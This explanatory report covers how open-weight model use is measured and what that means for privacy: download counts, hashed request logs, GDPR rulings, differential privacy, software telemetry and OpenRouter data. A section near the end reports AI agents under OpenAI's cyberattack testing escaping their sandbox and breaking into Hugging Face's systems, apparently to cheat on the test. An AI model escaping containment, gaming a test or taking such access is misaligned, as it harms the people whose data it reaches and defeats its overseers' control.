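Hugging Face can count only downloads from its own servers. Many developers also publish the same files on other sites, called mirrors. DeepSeek and Alibaba use ModelScope, a platform that Alibaba runs. IBM named Hugging Face as one of its top channels by number of downloads, along with Ollama and LM Studio, which are programs for running models on personal computers. The notes to the 2025 index acknowledge that weights released through one channel can spread through others without the developer's knowledge.

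In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads, a higher figure than Hugging Face had published on 14 August. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of the year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba's number was about a third larger than the platform's, but on eWeek's figures it is nearly 50% larger.

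The difference doesn't show that Alibaba inflated its total, because the company added up downloads from all platforms and all years, whereas Hugging Face reported seven months on its own site. But outsiders can't easily check the remaining downloads. Some of them presumably took place on ModelScope, where Alibaba keeps the count itself.

Derivatives cause a similar problem within Hugging Face, because downloads of a hobbyist's compressed version of Qwen count toward that version, not the original. An analyst can try to credit those downloads to the original, but not if the uploader didn't name it.

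The number of derivatives is itself a popular measure of influence. Unlike a download, a derivative shows that somebody did something with the model, but the amount of work varies widely. One person can publish a dozen compressed versions in an afternoon, and a hospital that spends months adapting a model may never upload it. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while TNW reports that Hugging Face counts 151,448 on its site. As with the downloads, the two figures may differ in scope.

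According to TNW, Hugging Face cautions in its report that its download figures leave out use through APIs, private deployments and models obtained elsewhere. This omission matters because a company that runs a model for a million users is a private deployment. Yet Hugging Face also calls Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing models to fine-tune and deploy. There is evidence for the fine-tuning part of this claim, because many people upload the models they fine-tune. There is much less evidence about deployment, and the claim goes further than counts of downloads and derivatives can support.

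### Downloads as a measure of popularity

Journalists and analysts still draw large conclusions from these counts. Fortune (2026) reported that downloads and derivatives have become one measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China. It said the rise of Qwen suggests that China's strategy of releasing capable, cheap and adaptable models is gaining ground abroad. That may be right, but download totals support it only to the extent that their errors affect Chinese and American models about equally, which nobody has shown.

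*The ATOM Report* (2026), an analysis of open models by a team that also publishes on the website Interconnects, relies mainly on Hugging Face's public totals for downloads and derivatives. It compares some models with a baseline, which cancels out distortions that affect all models alike. It infers that models from the United States remain relatively popular long after their release. Automated tests suggest another explanation. Programmers who wrote a model into their tests two years ago have little reason to take it out, so an old model can keep collecting downloads after people have stopped using it for anything else. The tests would have to be very numerous to explain the whole pattern, and nobody can tell from the public totals whether they are.

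*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used better data. It draws on Hugging Face's internal data, with repeat downloads removed, and covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Its best-known result is that Chinese developers overtook American ones in downloads in 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* (2025) put the Chinese share of downloads of popular new models at 44.2% and the American share at 27.9%.

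The Decoder's statement that these downloads "come from China" could be misread as describing where the downloaders are. Its table sorts downloads by who published the model, so a programmer in Ohio who downloads Qwen adds to China's share. Besides the lines for countries, the table has one for "users", with 13.9%, and one for publishers that are international or exist only online, with 7.2%. The figures don't show where people run the models, which is what the transparency index meant by use across geographies. None of the five developers could or would supply that information.

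The Decoder's table gives China 2.7 billion downloads. If that is 44.2%, the table's total is about 6.1 billion, nearly three times the study's 2.2 billion. Downloads of popular new models can't outnumber downloads of all models, so the two figures must use different counting methods or cover different periods. One likely reason is that the table includes repeat downloads and the study doesn't. Because both figures appear under the same title, a reader could misjudge even the number of downloads by a factor of almost three.

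### Better counts and what they cost

Counting each internet address only once a month corrects some errors in download counts but not others. If the automated test always runs from the same address, its 15,000 downloads count as one, the same as the company that serves a million people. This is fairer than counting all 15,000, but it still doesn't show how much more the company uses the model. If the test runs on rented machines with a new address each time, most of its downloads are still counted. And if 300 students download the model through one shared university address, the analyst counts them as one person.

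Counting accounts instead of addresses would avoid some of this, but people can download most models without logging in. Requiring a login would make the count of downloaders more accurate, but it would also give Hugging Face a record of who they are. Better counts therefore reduce privacy somewhat even when only a total is published, because somebody has to link each person's requests before discarding the repeats. The public would learn roughly how many people or organisations downloaded a model, but not how many of them ran it or for what purpose.

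For now, even the raw totals are unstable. In June 2026, the all-time download count for Qwen3.5-4B fell by 1,703,068. An obvious way to chart recent downloads from public data is to subtract an earlier all-time total from a later one, which would have given a figure of minus 1.7 million for that week. An analyst would notice a negative number, but would be less likely to notice a smaller correction in a month of strong growth, when the chart would only understate the growth.

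If Hugging Face was removing automated traffic in June, the lower total is more accurate and the earlier charts were wrong, but if the counter was faulty, the earlier charts are more accurate. Hugging Face staff could presumably tell which happened. Outsiders can avoid being misled only by saving dated copies of the counts and not reading much into differences smaller than the corrections they have already seen.

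Download counts can still be useful if read with that caution. If an old version with a known flaw still gets thousands of downloads a month, some person or program is still fetching it, and a warning on the model's page would be worth adding. The count is enough for this decision because the developer only needs to know whether the version is still being downloaded.

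## Does a release without telemetry protect the people who use the model?

A single download record can reveal something about a person, even though download counts reveal little about how people use a model. The clinic's download of gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose model, suggests only that somebody there is trying out AI. If the bookkeeper had instead downloaded a small model fine-tuned to advise people newly diagnosed with HIV, the repository's name would have been a clue to somebody's health. Leaving out telemetry keeps prompts from the developer but doesn't remove the download record, so how well it protects users depends on what they want to keep private and from whom.

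### Prompts on a private machine

If the bookkeeper runs gpt-oss-20b in a program that sends no telemetry, the patients' letters stay in the clinic, and the clinic doesn't have to rely on anyone else's promise to delete them. A company that runs a closed model may sincerely promise to delete the text, but it still holds the text for a while, and in that time an employee might read it or a court might order the company to keep it. A court could also order the clinic to hand over its copies, but the clinic would at least know about the order.

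Hugging Face relied on this kind of privacy in July 2026, when its staff investigated a break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried to analyze logs of more than 17,000 events with models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left Hugging Face. Z.AI would have had no way of knowing about this use of its model if Hugging Face had not disclosed it.

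OpenAI sees the clinic's download only as part of a total, unless it gates the model or buys Hugging Face's request-level log.

### Can a buyer of the log reverse the codes?

Somebody can find the address behind a hash in Hugging Face's "anonymized" log by hashing every possible address and looking for a match. This doesn't require reversing the hashes, which Hugging Face describes as "non-reversible".

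For IPv4, the older and still very common kind of internet address, this is easy. An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second, which a good graphics card can do with common formulas, can hash them all in about 4.3 seconds. At 32 bytes for each hash and 4 for each address, the full list takes up about 155 gigabytes, so the buyer can save it on a laptop and look up each hash there.

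The newer IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, so nobody can try all 2^128 possibilities. But a buyer who already suspects a particular address can check it by computing one hash. Similarly, the codes that stand for logged-in users are safe from this method only if outsiders can't guess or collect the user IDs used to compute them.

A platform could make guessing more expensive, but not impossible, by choosing a slow hash formula. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need almost 14 years to try all the IPv4 addresses, but someone who rented 5,000 processors would finish in a day.

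A secret key works much better. The platform combines each address with a long random number, which it keeps secret, before hashing it. Without the key, a buyer can't calculate the code for any address, so it can't build a list matching addresses to codes. The buyer could try to find the key by downloading one of its own models from a known address, finding the resulting code in the log and testing keys until one produces that code. At a billion keys a second, trying every possibility would again take about four seconds for a 32-bit key, but about 10^22 years for a random 128-bit key.

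The key has to be truly random, though, and even specialists can get this wrong. The Tor Project makes software for private browsing, and its Snowflake system uses volunteers' computers to relay traffic for people in censored countries. To measure how quickly these volunteers come and go, the project planned to hash each volunteer's IP address together with a secret random string. The Tor Project's *Mistakenly collected proxy churn measurements on the Snowflake broker have been deleted* explains that the string in the first version was not properly random. If the project had published the measurements, other people could have checked whether a given address had probably belonged to a volunteer during that period. The project deleted the file before publishing anything.

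Hugging Face's documentation for the log doesn't give the hash formula or mention a key. The term "non-reversible" accurately describes any sound hash, with or without a key, so it doesn't show whether Hugging Face uses one. Its engineers may well do so, since the weakness of plain hashes is well known in their field, but people who download models have to trust that they do.

### Picking out one person

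Even a perfect key doesn't prevent a buyer from recognising somebody by the other details in the log. Suppose 600 people download a specialised medical model in a month, 5% of them are in the United Kingdom, and 2% of those are in the clinic's town. The town's expected number of downloaders is 600 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.6. If the log contains a code from that town, it probably belongs to one person or one office, and a buyer who knows that the town has only one clinic of the right kind can guess whose it is.

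A user of a popular model is harder to identify, but a few ordinary details can still be enough. With 600,000 downloaders and the same percentages, 600 are in the town. If one in 20 of them uses the same version of the same software, 30 remain. If their downloads are spread evenly over the month and the buyer knows the day, about one remains. These figures are invented, and in reality the details overlap (people in one office tend to use the same software), so they would narrow the group less than they do here.

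The buyer has to get some of these details from another source. The bookkeeper might reveal them by posting in a public forum that the download had failed that morning. If the publisher gates one of its models, the access report is a better source because it lists a name and a time for each request. Many people presumably download a model within minutes of getting access, and anyone who has to log in to download it appears in the log under a code for their account. If only one code from the right country appears in those minutes, the publisher can match it to a name.

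Once a buyer knows who one line refers to, it knows who every line with the same code refers to. It can then see which of its other models that person has downloaded, including ungated ones, provided the person was logged in. Hugging Face limits what a buyer can learn by selling each publisher only the records for its own repositories. This leaves little for a publisher with two models to learn, but one with hundreds could still learn a fair amount about a person's interests.

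Hugging Face could limit tracking further by changing the key every month. Publishers could still count different downloaders within a month, but they couldn't follow anyone from one month to the next. Hugging Face's documentation doesn't state how long a code stays the same.

Most publishers probably buy the log to count their users and have no interest in identifying anyone. Locations inferred from IP addresses are also often wrong, and a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through its own servers, can hide the user's location. But whether a buyer can identify someone depends on how Hugging Face calculates the codes and what else the buyer knows, even though the word "anonymized" suggests that identification is impossible.

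### Anonymous and pseudonymised data in EU law

The European Union's GDPR governs what companies may do with personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, which don't relate to anyone identifiable. Pseudonymised data fall in between. Nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information, such as a list matching names to codes, which the organisation must keep separately and protect.

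Lawyers long disagreed about whether pseudonymised data are personal data in the hands of someone who doesn't have the additional information needed to identify people. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code that only the SRB could link to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, received five complaints that the SRB had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

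The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could look up the names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. Courts consider the cost, time and technology that identification would require. They disregard a method if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate effort.

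The Court still set aside an earlier judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back to the lower court, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). When an organisation collects people's data, it has to tell them who will receive it. The SRB knew who everyone was at that point, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anybody later.

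The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but courts must interpret its principles in the same way as the matching ones in the GDPR, so the reasoning should also apply to companies. The ruling would not bind a court in Britain, which now has its own version of the GDPR, so suppose the clinic is in Dublin and the bookkeeper downloads the model through a personal account.

The bookkeeper's line in the log is personal data for Hugging Face as long as the company has the key or the original user ID. Hugging Face should therefore have told the bookkeeper, when it collected the data, what kinds of recipients would get it, even if no buyer could ever identify anyone.

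Whether the log is personal data for the buyer depends on how Hugging Face hashed the IP addresses and what other information the buyer has. If Hugging Face used a plain hash of an IPv4 address, reversing it takes four seconds of computing, which is hardly a disproportionate effort, so the line may well count as personal data. If Hugging Face used a secret key, a buyer that can match the log to its own list of names from a gated model probably still holds personal data, but one that has only the log, for a very popular model, has a good argument that its data are anonymous.

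Even that publisher has to be careful about passing the log on. The Court held that pseudonymised data count as personal when they are transferred to someone who might reasonably be able to identify the people concerned. An internet provider, for instance, could compare the times in the log with its own connection records. The Court also cited its 2016 *Breyer* judgment, in which it held that data were personal because their holder had legal means of getting the missing details from someone else. A publisher that could get a court order requiring Hugging Face to name a downloader might be in a similar position.

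Regulators are still working out what the ruling means in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on 7 July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that the draft follows the Court, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. One of the draft's criteria, as summarised by the law firm William Fry, is that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in a different dataset. A request-level log would often fail this when the buyer also has a list of names. The log could still count as anonymous, but the organisation would have to analyse whether the link would allow identification in practice.

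The guidelines may change, since the consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The European Commission has also proposed writing its own reading of the ruling into legislation. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that approach in February 2026.

### Publishing counts with noise

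A publisher can measure its model's popularity from daily download totals, without a record of each request. Hugging Face already sells these totals, which are much safer than individual records, but an exact total can still reveal who downloaded a model. If a publisher's own tests account for three downloads of a small model every day and Tuesday's total is four, the publisher knows that one came from outside. If the bookkeeper had mentioned the model to the publisher on Monday, the publisher could easily guess who downloaded it.

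Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can reveal about any one person. Imagine two versions of the platform's records that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. A way of publishing figures is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr(result in S, with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, without them)

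and if the same is true with the two versions swapped. The number e is about 2.718. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and with ε = 0 the results would not depend on the records at all.

The standard way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise. Suppose Hugging Face counts at most one download per person per day, so that nobody can change a day's total by more than 1. It then adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, in which values near zero are most likely and the probability falls exponentially with distance from zero. The probability density at x is e^(−|x|/b) / (2b), where b sets the spread of the noise. Removing one person from the records shifts this curve by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). With b = 1 the factor is e, so ε = 1. The standard deviation of the noise is b × √2, or about 1.4 downloads.

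For a model with 600 downloads a day, an error of 1.4 is about 0.2%, which the publisher would hardly notice. For a model with four, the error is 35%, and the published figure is wrong by more than 2 on about one day in seven. If Hugging Face added this noise to its sample figures for CodeBERTa-small-v1, a day with two downloads could easily appear busier than a day with four. Owners of small models lose the most accuracy, and their users most need protection.

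In return, the bookkeeper gets a guarantee that holds no matter what else the publisher knows. A publisher that thinks there is a 50% chance that the bookkeeper downloaded the model on Tuesday can't become more than 73% sure by looking at Tuesday's figure. If it starts at 1%, it can't become more than 2.7% sure.

The guarantee weakens as Hugging Face publishes more figures, because the privacy losses add up. Thirty daily figures with ε = 1 have a combined limit of 30, and e^30 is about ten trillion, a limit too loose to give meaningful protection. This matters most for people who download a model every day, for instance through an automated test. A publisher that knew about all the other downloads could add up the 30 figures and tell fairly easily whether such a person was included, because they would add 30 to the total, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 7.7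 (√30 × 1.4). Someone who downloaded the model on a single day affects only one figure, so the publisher still learns little about whether they downloaded it.

Hugging Face could hold the whole month to ε = 1 by allowing each day only a thirtieth of it. The standard deviation would then be about 42 downloads a day, which is 7% of a daily count of 600 but more than ten times a count of four. For a small model, it would be better to publish one figure a month and count each person once. The standard deviation would again be 1.4, or about 1.4% of the total for a model with 100 downloaders. The publisher would lose the daily figures, but it could learn little from them at four downloads a day.

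Hugging Face would have to add the noise to each figure only once, because a publisher that could request the same figure repeatedly with fresh noise could average the noise away. It would also have to recognise repeat downloads by the same person. Someone who downloaded a model without logging in, once at home and once at work, would count twice, and their limit for that day would be 2. To recognise people, Hugging Face would still have to process their accounts and addresses. The noise protects the bookkeeper from readers of the published figures, but not from Hugging Face's staff, a court or an intruder.

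### The platform's staff and the courts

If Hugging Face still has the original addresses and user IDs, its staff don't have to reverse the codes. Even if the company kept only codes, an employee with the key could calculate the code for the clinic's address and search the log for it. The company's internal rules about who may look at what are the bookkeeper's main protection from the staff.

Courts and prosecutors can ask for any data a platform holds. No public case shows how Hugging Face would respond to a demand for download records, but the Python Package Index (PyPI) has described its experience with subpoenas in detail. In March and April 2023, the Python Software Foundation received three subpoenas from the US Department of Justice concerning five PyPI usernames. The foundation got no explanation of the legal circumstances, and its lawyers advised that it had to comply.

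The department wanted the five users' names, postal and email addresses, connection and session records, IP addresses and payment details, and a list of the packages they had uploaded, according to PyPI (2023), which published the full list of demands. It also wanted "IP download logs" for those packages, which would have included anyone who had downloaded one, whether or not they had anything to do with the investigation.

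PyPI handed over the five users' email addresses and the IP addresses from which they had logged in and uploaded files. Its records of changes to packages went back to November 2002. But it kept no download logs with IP addresses, so it answered the demand for download records by searching the public dataset of PyPI downloads, which anyone could have done. The downloaders' privacy therefore didn't depend on PyPI resisting the subpoenas.

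A similar demand to Hugging Face for the download logs of every model uploaded by a certain account might turn out differently. If the company has kept the original user IDs, or the key to the codes in the log it sells, it could probably name the accounts that downloaded them.

Two days after publishing its account of the subpoenas, PyPI (2023) explained how it was reducing the number of IP addresses it stored. It had begun exploring this in 2020, before the subpoenas, which led it to start drawing up new policies on how long to keep data and how to answer governments. Staff deleted the addresses in a journal of package changes after finding that their only use was for display to administrators. For most other purposes, they replaced addresses with hashes and a rough location. Fastly, which delivers most of PyPI's files, now hashes each address before passing the request on, so PyPI's own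 servers usually don't see the original address.

PyPI is more open than Hugging Face about the weakness of hashes. It acknowledges that someone could work out a hashed address by trying every possible address, and says it adds a secret value, called a salt, which it stores separately from the hashes. An intruder who copied only the database couldn't reverse the hashes, but a court could presumably order PyPI to use the salt to check whether a particular address appears in its records. Deleting the journal's addresses gave stronger protection, because nobody, including PyPI, can recover them.

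PyPI also had a reason not to delete everything, since it still needed IP addresses to limit the rate of requests and trace abuse, and it hadn't worked out how to deal with abuse without them. A hosting platform for models has the same problem. If somebody uses thousands of connections to overload it, or uploads malicious files from a series of new accounts, IP addresses are among the few things that link the events.

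### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in that Hugging Face's staff investigated using GLM-5.2 gives recent evidence about what an intruder might learn. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks. They escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test.

In its first notice, on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for its services. At the time, it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It published a fuller account later that month, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026).

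Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of that account. According to the summary, the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. Otherwise, "the only customer records read were operational metadata tied to search queries" on the server people use to browse datasets.

Download records are not on this list. If the summary is complete, the agents did not read any customers' download records, and the bookkeeper's download of gpt-oss-20b stayed private. But this conclusion depends on the word "only", because Hugging Face does not mention download logs by name in the summary. The search metadata may be more revealing than a download record, because a search can show what a person was looking for. The summary doesn't make clear whether the metadata included the search terms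 or could be linked to individuals.

The agents also reached parts of Hugging Face's systems beyond the five datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists an internal database, some of the company's code repositories and a stored object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no sign of anyone copying a database in bulk, but Dubach notes that this finding covers only the logs investigators reviewed and doesn't prove that no data got out.

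Hugging Face changed the credentials that it knew the agents had accessed and advised its users to change their access tokens. This works for a stolen password or token because the old one stops working. Changing the key behind the codes in the request-level log, if Hugging Face uses one, would be much less effective. A new key would protect only future logs, and anyone with both the old key and an old log could still work out the addresses in that log. Nothing in the summary suggests that the agents found such a key.

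## Which programs and services report on use after the download?

The weights of an open-weight model are only numbers in files, so any reporting on use comes from the programs that download and run them. Some of these programs report unless the user turns reporting off. The makers say their programs don't send prompts when the model runs on the user's own machine. Inference providers receive every prompt, and their terms determine what they keep.

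### Programs on the user's own machine

vLLM, a program that organisations often use to serve one model to many people, sends a report to its developers' server each time it starts. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* comes from a machine in Google's cloud. It lists 24 processor cores, two NVIDIA L4 graphics cards, the version of vLLM, ten settings and the model's architecture, OPTForCausalLM. An architecture is a general design that many models share, so the clinic's gpt-oss-20b would normally look the same in these reports as a derivative that somebody had fine-tuned to write scam emails.

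vLLM then sends a shorter message every ten minutes, with the time and a random code for that run of the program. Neither message has a field for prompts or answers, according to the public source code of vLLM. The ten-minute messages do reveal something that download counts miss. A server that runs from 1 January to 1 June may add only one download, but it sends about 21,700 messages. They show that the server was on, not that anybody asked it a question. The code also lets vLLM's developers attach other figures to each message, such as performance measurements, so a later version could report more. Users can check, because vLLM saves a copy of each report on their machine.

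Many programs fetch models through Hugging Face's client library, huggingface_hub, which also contains the telemetry code for Hugging Face's other libraries. This telemetry is on by default. Each message can include a topic, a library's name and version, and a description of the user's software, according to a copy of the code from Hugging Face. Each library's makers decide what to report. TRL, a library for fine-tuning language models, sends one message each time someone sets up a training run, as Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* explains. Text Generation Inference, a program for serving models, sends a signal every 15 minutes. It does so only if it runs inside Docker, a system that packages software with everything it needs, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*.

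Turning off telemetry doesn't stop the client library from contacting Hugging Face. Each time a program calls the library's download function, the function checks for a newer version of the model, even if the clinic has already saved a copy. If the bookkeeper has logged in, the library also sends the login token with that check, although a public model doesn't require one. Hugging Face could then link the bookkeeper's account to each time the program loaded the model. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* lists separate settings for turning off telemetry, withholding the token and working offline. The offline setting stops both the telemetry and the version checks, so it would suit the clinic best once the model is on its computer.

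Since April 2026, the library has also reported when a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code for a user, is using it, by adding the agent's name to the User-Agent header of each request. Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) reports 48.6 million requests from 39,500 users of Claude Code by early June, or about 1,230 each. Hugging Face's public dataset gives only each agent's share of the traffic. But the request-level log it sells to publishers includes the User-Agent header, so a developer that buys the log could presumably see which requests for its models came from a coding agent.

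Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company behind the Ollama app has no access to prompts or answers that people process locally. The company may collect the app's version, the number of requests and metadata about model downloads. The policy doesn't make clear whether the number of requests includes those to local models. If it does, Ollama could learn how many requests a user made, but not what they contained.

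LM Studio (2026) states that its app "does not include telemetry". Yet when the app checks for updates, the company receives the app's version, the operating system and the IP address, and it uses this information partly to learn what hardware and software its users have. This is still a small amount of telemetry. The company also receives anonymised search terms when people look for models in the app.

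llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs GGUF files, has no known telemetry. It can fetch models directly from Hugging Face, and those requests leave an ordinary download record.

| Program | What it sends, apart from model downloads | Who receives it | On by default? | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face client library | Library names and versions, software details, checks for newer files, login token | Hugging Face | Yes | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` for telemetry; `HF_HUB_DISABLE_IMPLICIT_TOKEN=1` for the token; `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` for all contact |
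| vLLM | Hardware, cloud provider, model architecture, settings, a message every ten minutes | The vLLM project | Yes | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1`, `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` or a file named `do_not_track` |
| Ollama | Possibly the app's version and number of requests | Ollama | Unclear from the policy | The policy gives no setting |
| LM Studio | App version, operating system and IP address at update checks; search terms | LM Studio's maker, Element Labs | Yes | The policy gives no setting, but the app can run offline |
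| llama.cpp | Nothing known | Nobody | No | Not needed |

None of these projects describes sending individual reports to model developers, so OpenAI wouldn't learn from them that the clinic exists. OpenAI can read whatever the projects publish, such as the cleaned and aggregated part of vLLM's data. Sometimes the same organisation makes both the model and the software. Hugging Face, for example, helped develop StarCoder and also received whatever its own libraries reported about people using that model.

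### What inference providers keep

An inference provider has to process a prompt to answer it, but it doesn't have to store it. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it "does not monitor or log foundation model input" on watsonx, its AI platform. If the clinic used Granite there, it would get some of the privacy of running the model itself, but would have to trust IBM to keep its word. The statement covers the content of prompts, not their volume, so it is consistent with IBM's ranking of watsonx by tokens consumed.

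Ollama and LM Studio also offer cloud models. Both companies say they process prompts sent to these models only briefly and don't keep them, and LM Studio says the providers it uses work under the same or equivalent terms. The bookkeeper could therefore keep some letters on the clinic's computer and send others to a provider from the same app, depending on which model is selected.

OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through a single API and passes each request to one of more than 60 inference providers. At least two companies therefore handle every prompt, and a careful customer has to read both sets of terms. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter logs each request's time, model, provider, token count, speed and geographic routing details. Customers who let OpenRouter analyse their prompts pay lower prices.

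OpenRouter sorts about 0.25% of prompts by topic, using up to the first 1,000 characters of each. Aubakirova and colleagues write that the sorting happens entirely within OpenRouter's infrastructure, but also that the classifier uses Google's text-classification API, which normally runs on Google's servers. If it does so here, Google receives the sampled text too.

### What OpenRouter's logs show about open models

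Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used these logs to study more than 100 trillion tokens. They had the logged details and the topic labels, but not the prompts or answers. Most of their analysis covers the 13 months to the end of November 2025, but the figures on topics begin in May 2025.

Open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Roleplay, which includes storytelling and games, made up about 52% of their use, and programming 15–20%, a breakdown that download counts can't provide. A study of OpenRouter's usage data suggests that people choose open models for roleplay partly because these often have weaker content filters.

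DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter over the period, compared with 5.59 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen models. Yet Qwen is far ahead in downloads on Hugging Face, a mismatch *The ATOM Report* also notes. Model size probably explains much of the difference. Many Qwen models are small enough to run on a laptop, while few people can afford the hardware for DeepSeek's largest models, so most users pay a provider to run them. Ranking the two developers by downloads alone, or by OpenRouter tokens alone, would be misleading.

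The study leaves out people who run models on their own hardware, companies' internal systems and much other business use. Small models lost share on OpenRouter, but the study acknowledges that their total use may have grown, because people often run them at home. It calls OpenRouter "a representative lens" on how people use language models, which is too strong because OpenRouter's data exclude users like the clinic.

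Another weakness of the roleplay figure is that it comes from customers who agreed to have their prompts analysed in return for a discount, and a hobbyist writing fantasy stories has less reason to refuse than a company with confidential documents. Counting tokens also gives long conversations more weight than short ones. Roleplay does seem to be a large part of open-model use on OpenRouter, but 52% is not an estimate of the share of people who use open models for it. The location data are also rough because they are based on customers' billing addresses, which may put a whole company's staff in one country.

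The figures are also ageing quickly. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in a week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is more than twice the number in the headline of the 2025 study. One DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of the 210 trillion. A service that has grown 29-fold in a year may well have a different mix of customers. Vercel, a cloud company for web developers, runs a similar service. Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on that service in August 2026, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026), but the figure doesn't cover AI use elsewhere.

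OpenRouter also publishes a breakdown of each model's tokens by twelve categories of use. Programming makes up half of the classified tokens across all its models, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). OpenAI can therefore look up roughly how much people use gpt-oss through OpenRouter, and for what, without receiving anyone's prompts. This is probably the best free usage data available to developers of open-weight models, though it covers only one intermediary.

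Combining several companies' figures helps only a little. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) relies mainly on three startups that run open models for customers (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI) and on OpenRouter's data, and it still calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably run open models on a large scale too, but Lambert had not seen either company report that use separately.

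### The argument over telemetry in Go

Programmers have already argued at length about whether open-source software should report on its users. In February 2023, Russ Cox, the Google engineer who then led work on the Go programming language, proposed adding telemetry to Go's toolchain, the programs that turn Go code into working software. Maintainers of open-source projects often don't know how many people use a tool or whether the latest release broke something. In *Should OSS Projects Have Telemetry?*, Rickard recalled having the same difficulty while maintaining several large projects.

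Under the original plan, described in *The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023), each installation would keep weekly counts in files on the user's own machine. The project would use a public review to decide which counts to collect. Collection would be on by default, but users could easily opt out.

Most of the objections to Go's proposed telemetry were about having it on by default. In the mailing-list discussion that Cox (2023) opened under the title *Go and telemetry*, Jan Mercl liked most of the approach but called opting out "a non-starter". Others didn't trust Google with the data. The Go team initially rejected an opt-in system because it expected so few people to join that the data would be of little value, according to Golang Weekly's *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default*.

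Each side had a reasonable point. Reporting by default lets the project collect a little data from a broad range of users, but many of them won't know about it. With an opt-in system, everyone who reports has agreed to do so, but they may differ from other users. On 24 February, about two weeks after the proposal, Cox agreed to make reporting opt-in. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) sets out the new plan and describes the feedback as mostly constructive and positive.

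Since 2019, Go has by default downloaded packages through a server that Google runs under its own privacy policy, as It's FOSS noted when covering the dispute. A programmer who never turned on telemetry could therefore still leave download records with Google, much as the bookkeeper does with Hugging Face.

In current versions of Go, the toolchain keeps counts of named events on the user's machine and uploads nothing unless the user runs `go telemetry on`. Another command turns off the local counts too. If the user opts in, Go may send a weekly report containing only counts that have passed the public review. The user keeps a copy, and the reports go into a public dataset, according to Go's *Privacy Policy*, so Google's staff and outside programmers can study the same data.

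Once enough people have opted in, Go will also skip some reports at random. This costs little accuracy, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of reports, not on the number of users. To estimate a share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and in the least favourable case, a project needs

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600 reports.

With a million participating installations, each would have to report only about once every two years.

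The design still requires some trust. On Go's issue tracker, one participant pointed out that a toolchain could be written to hide information in an innocent-looking series of words or numbers. People who opt in therefore rely on the code being public and on somebody reading it.

### The same design for model software

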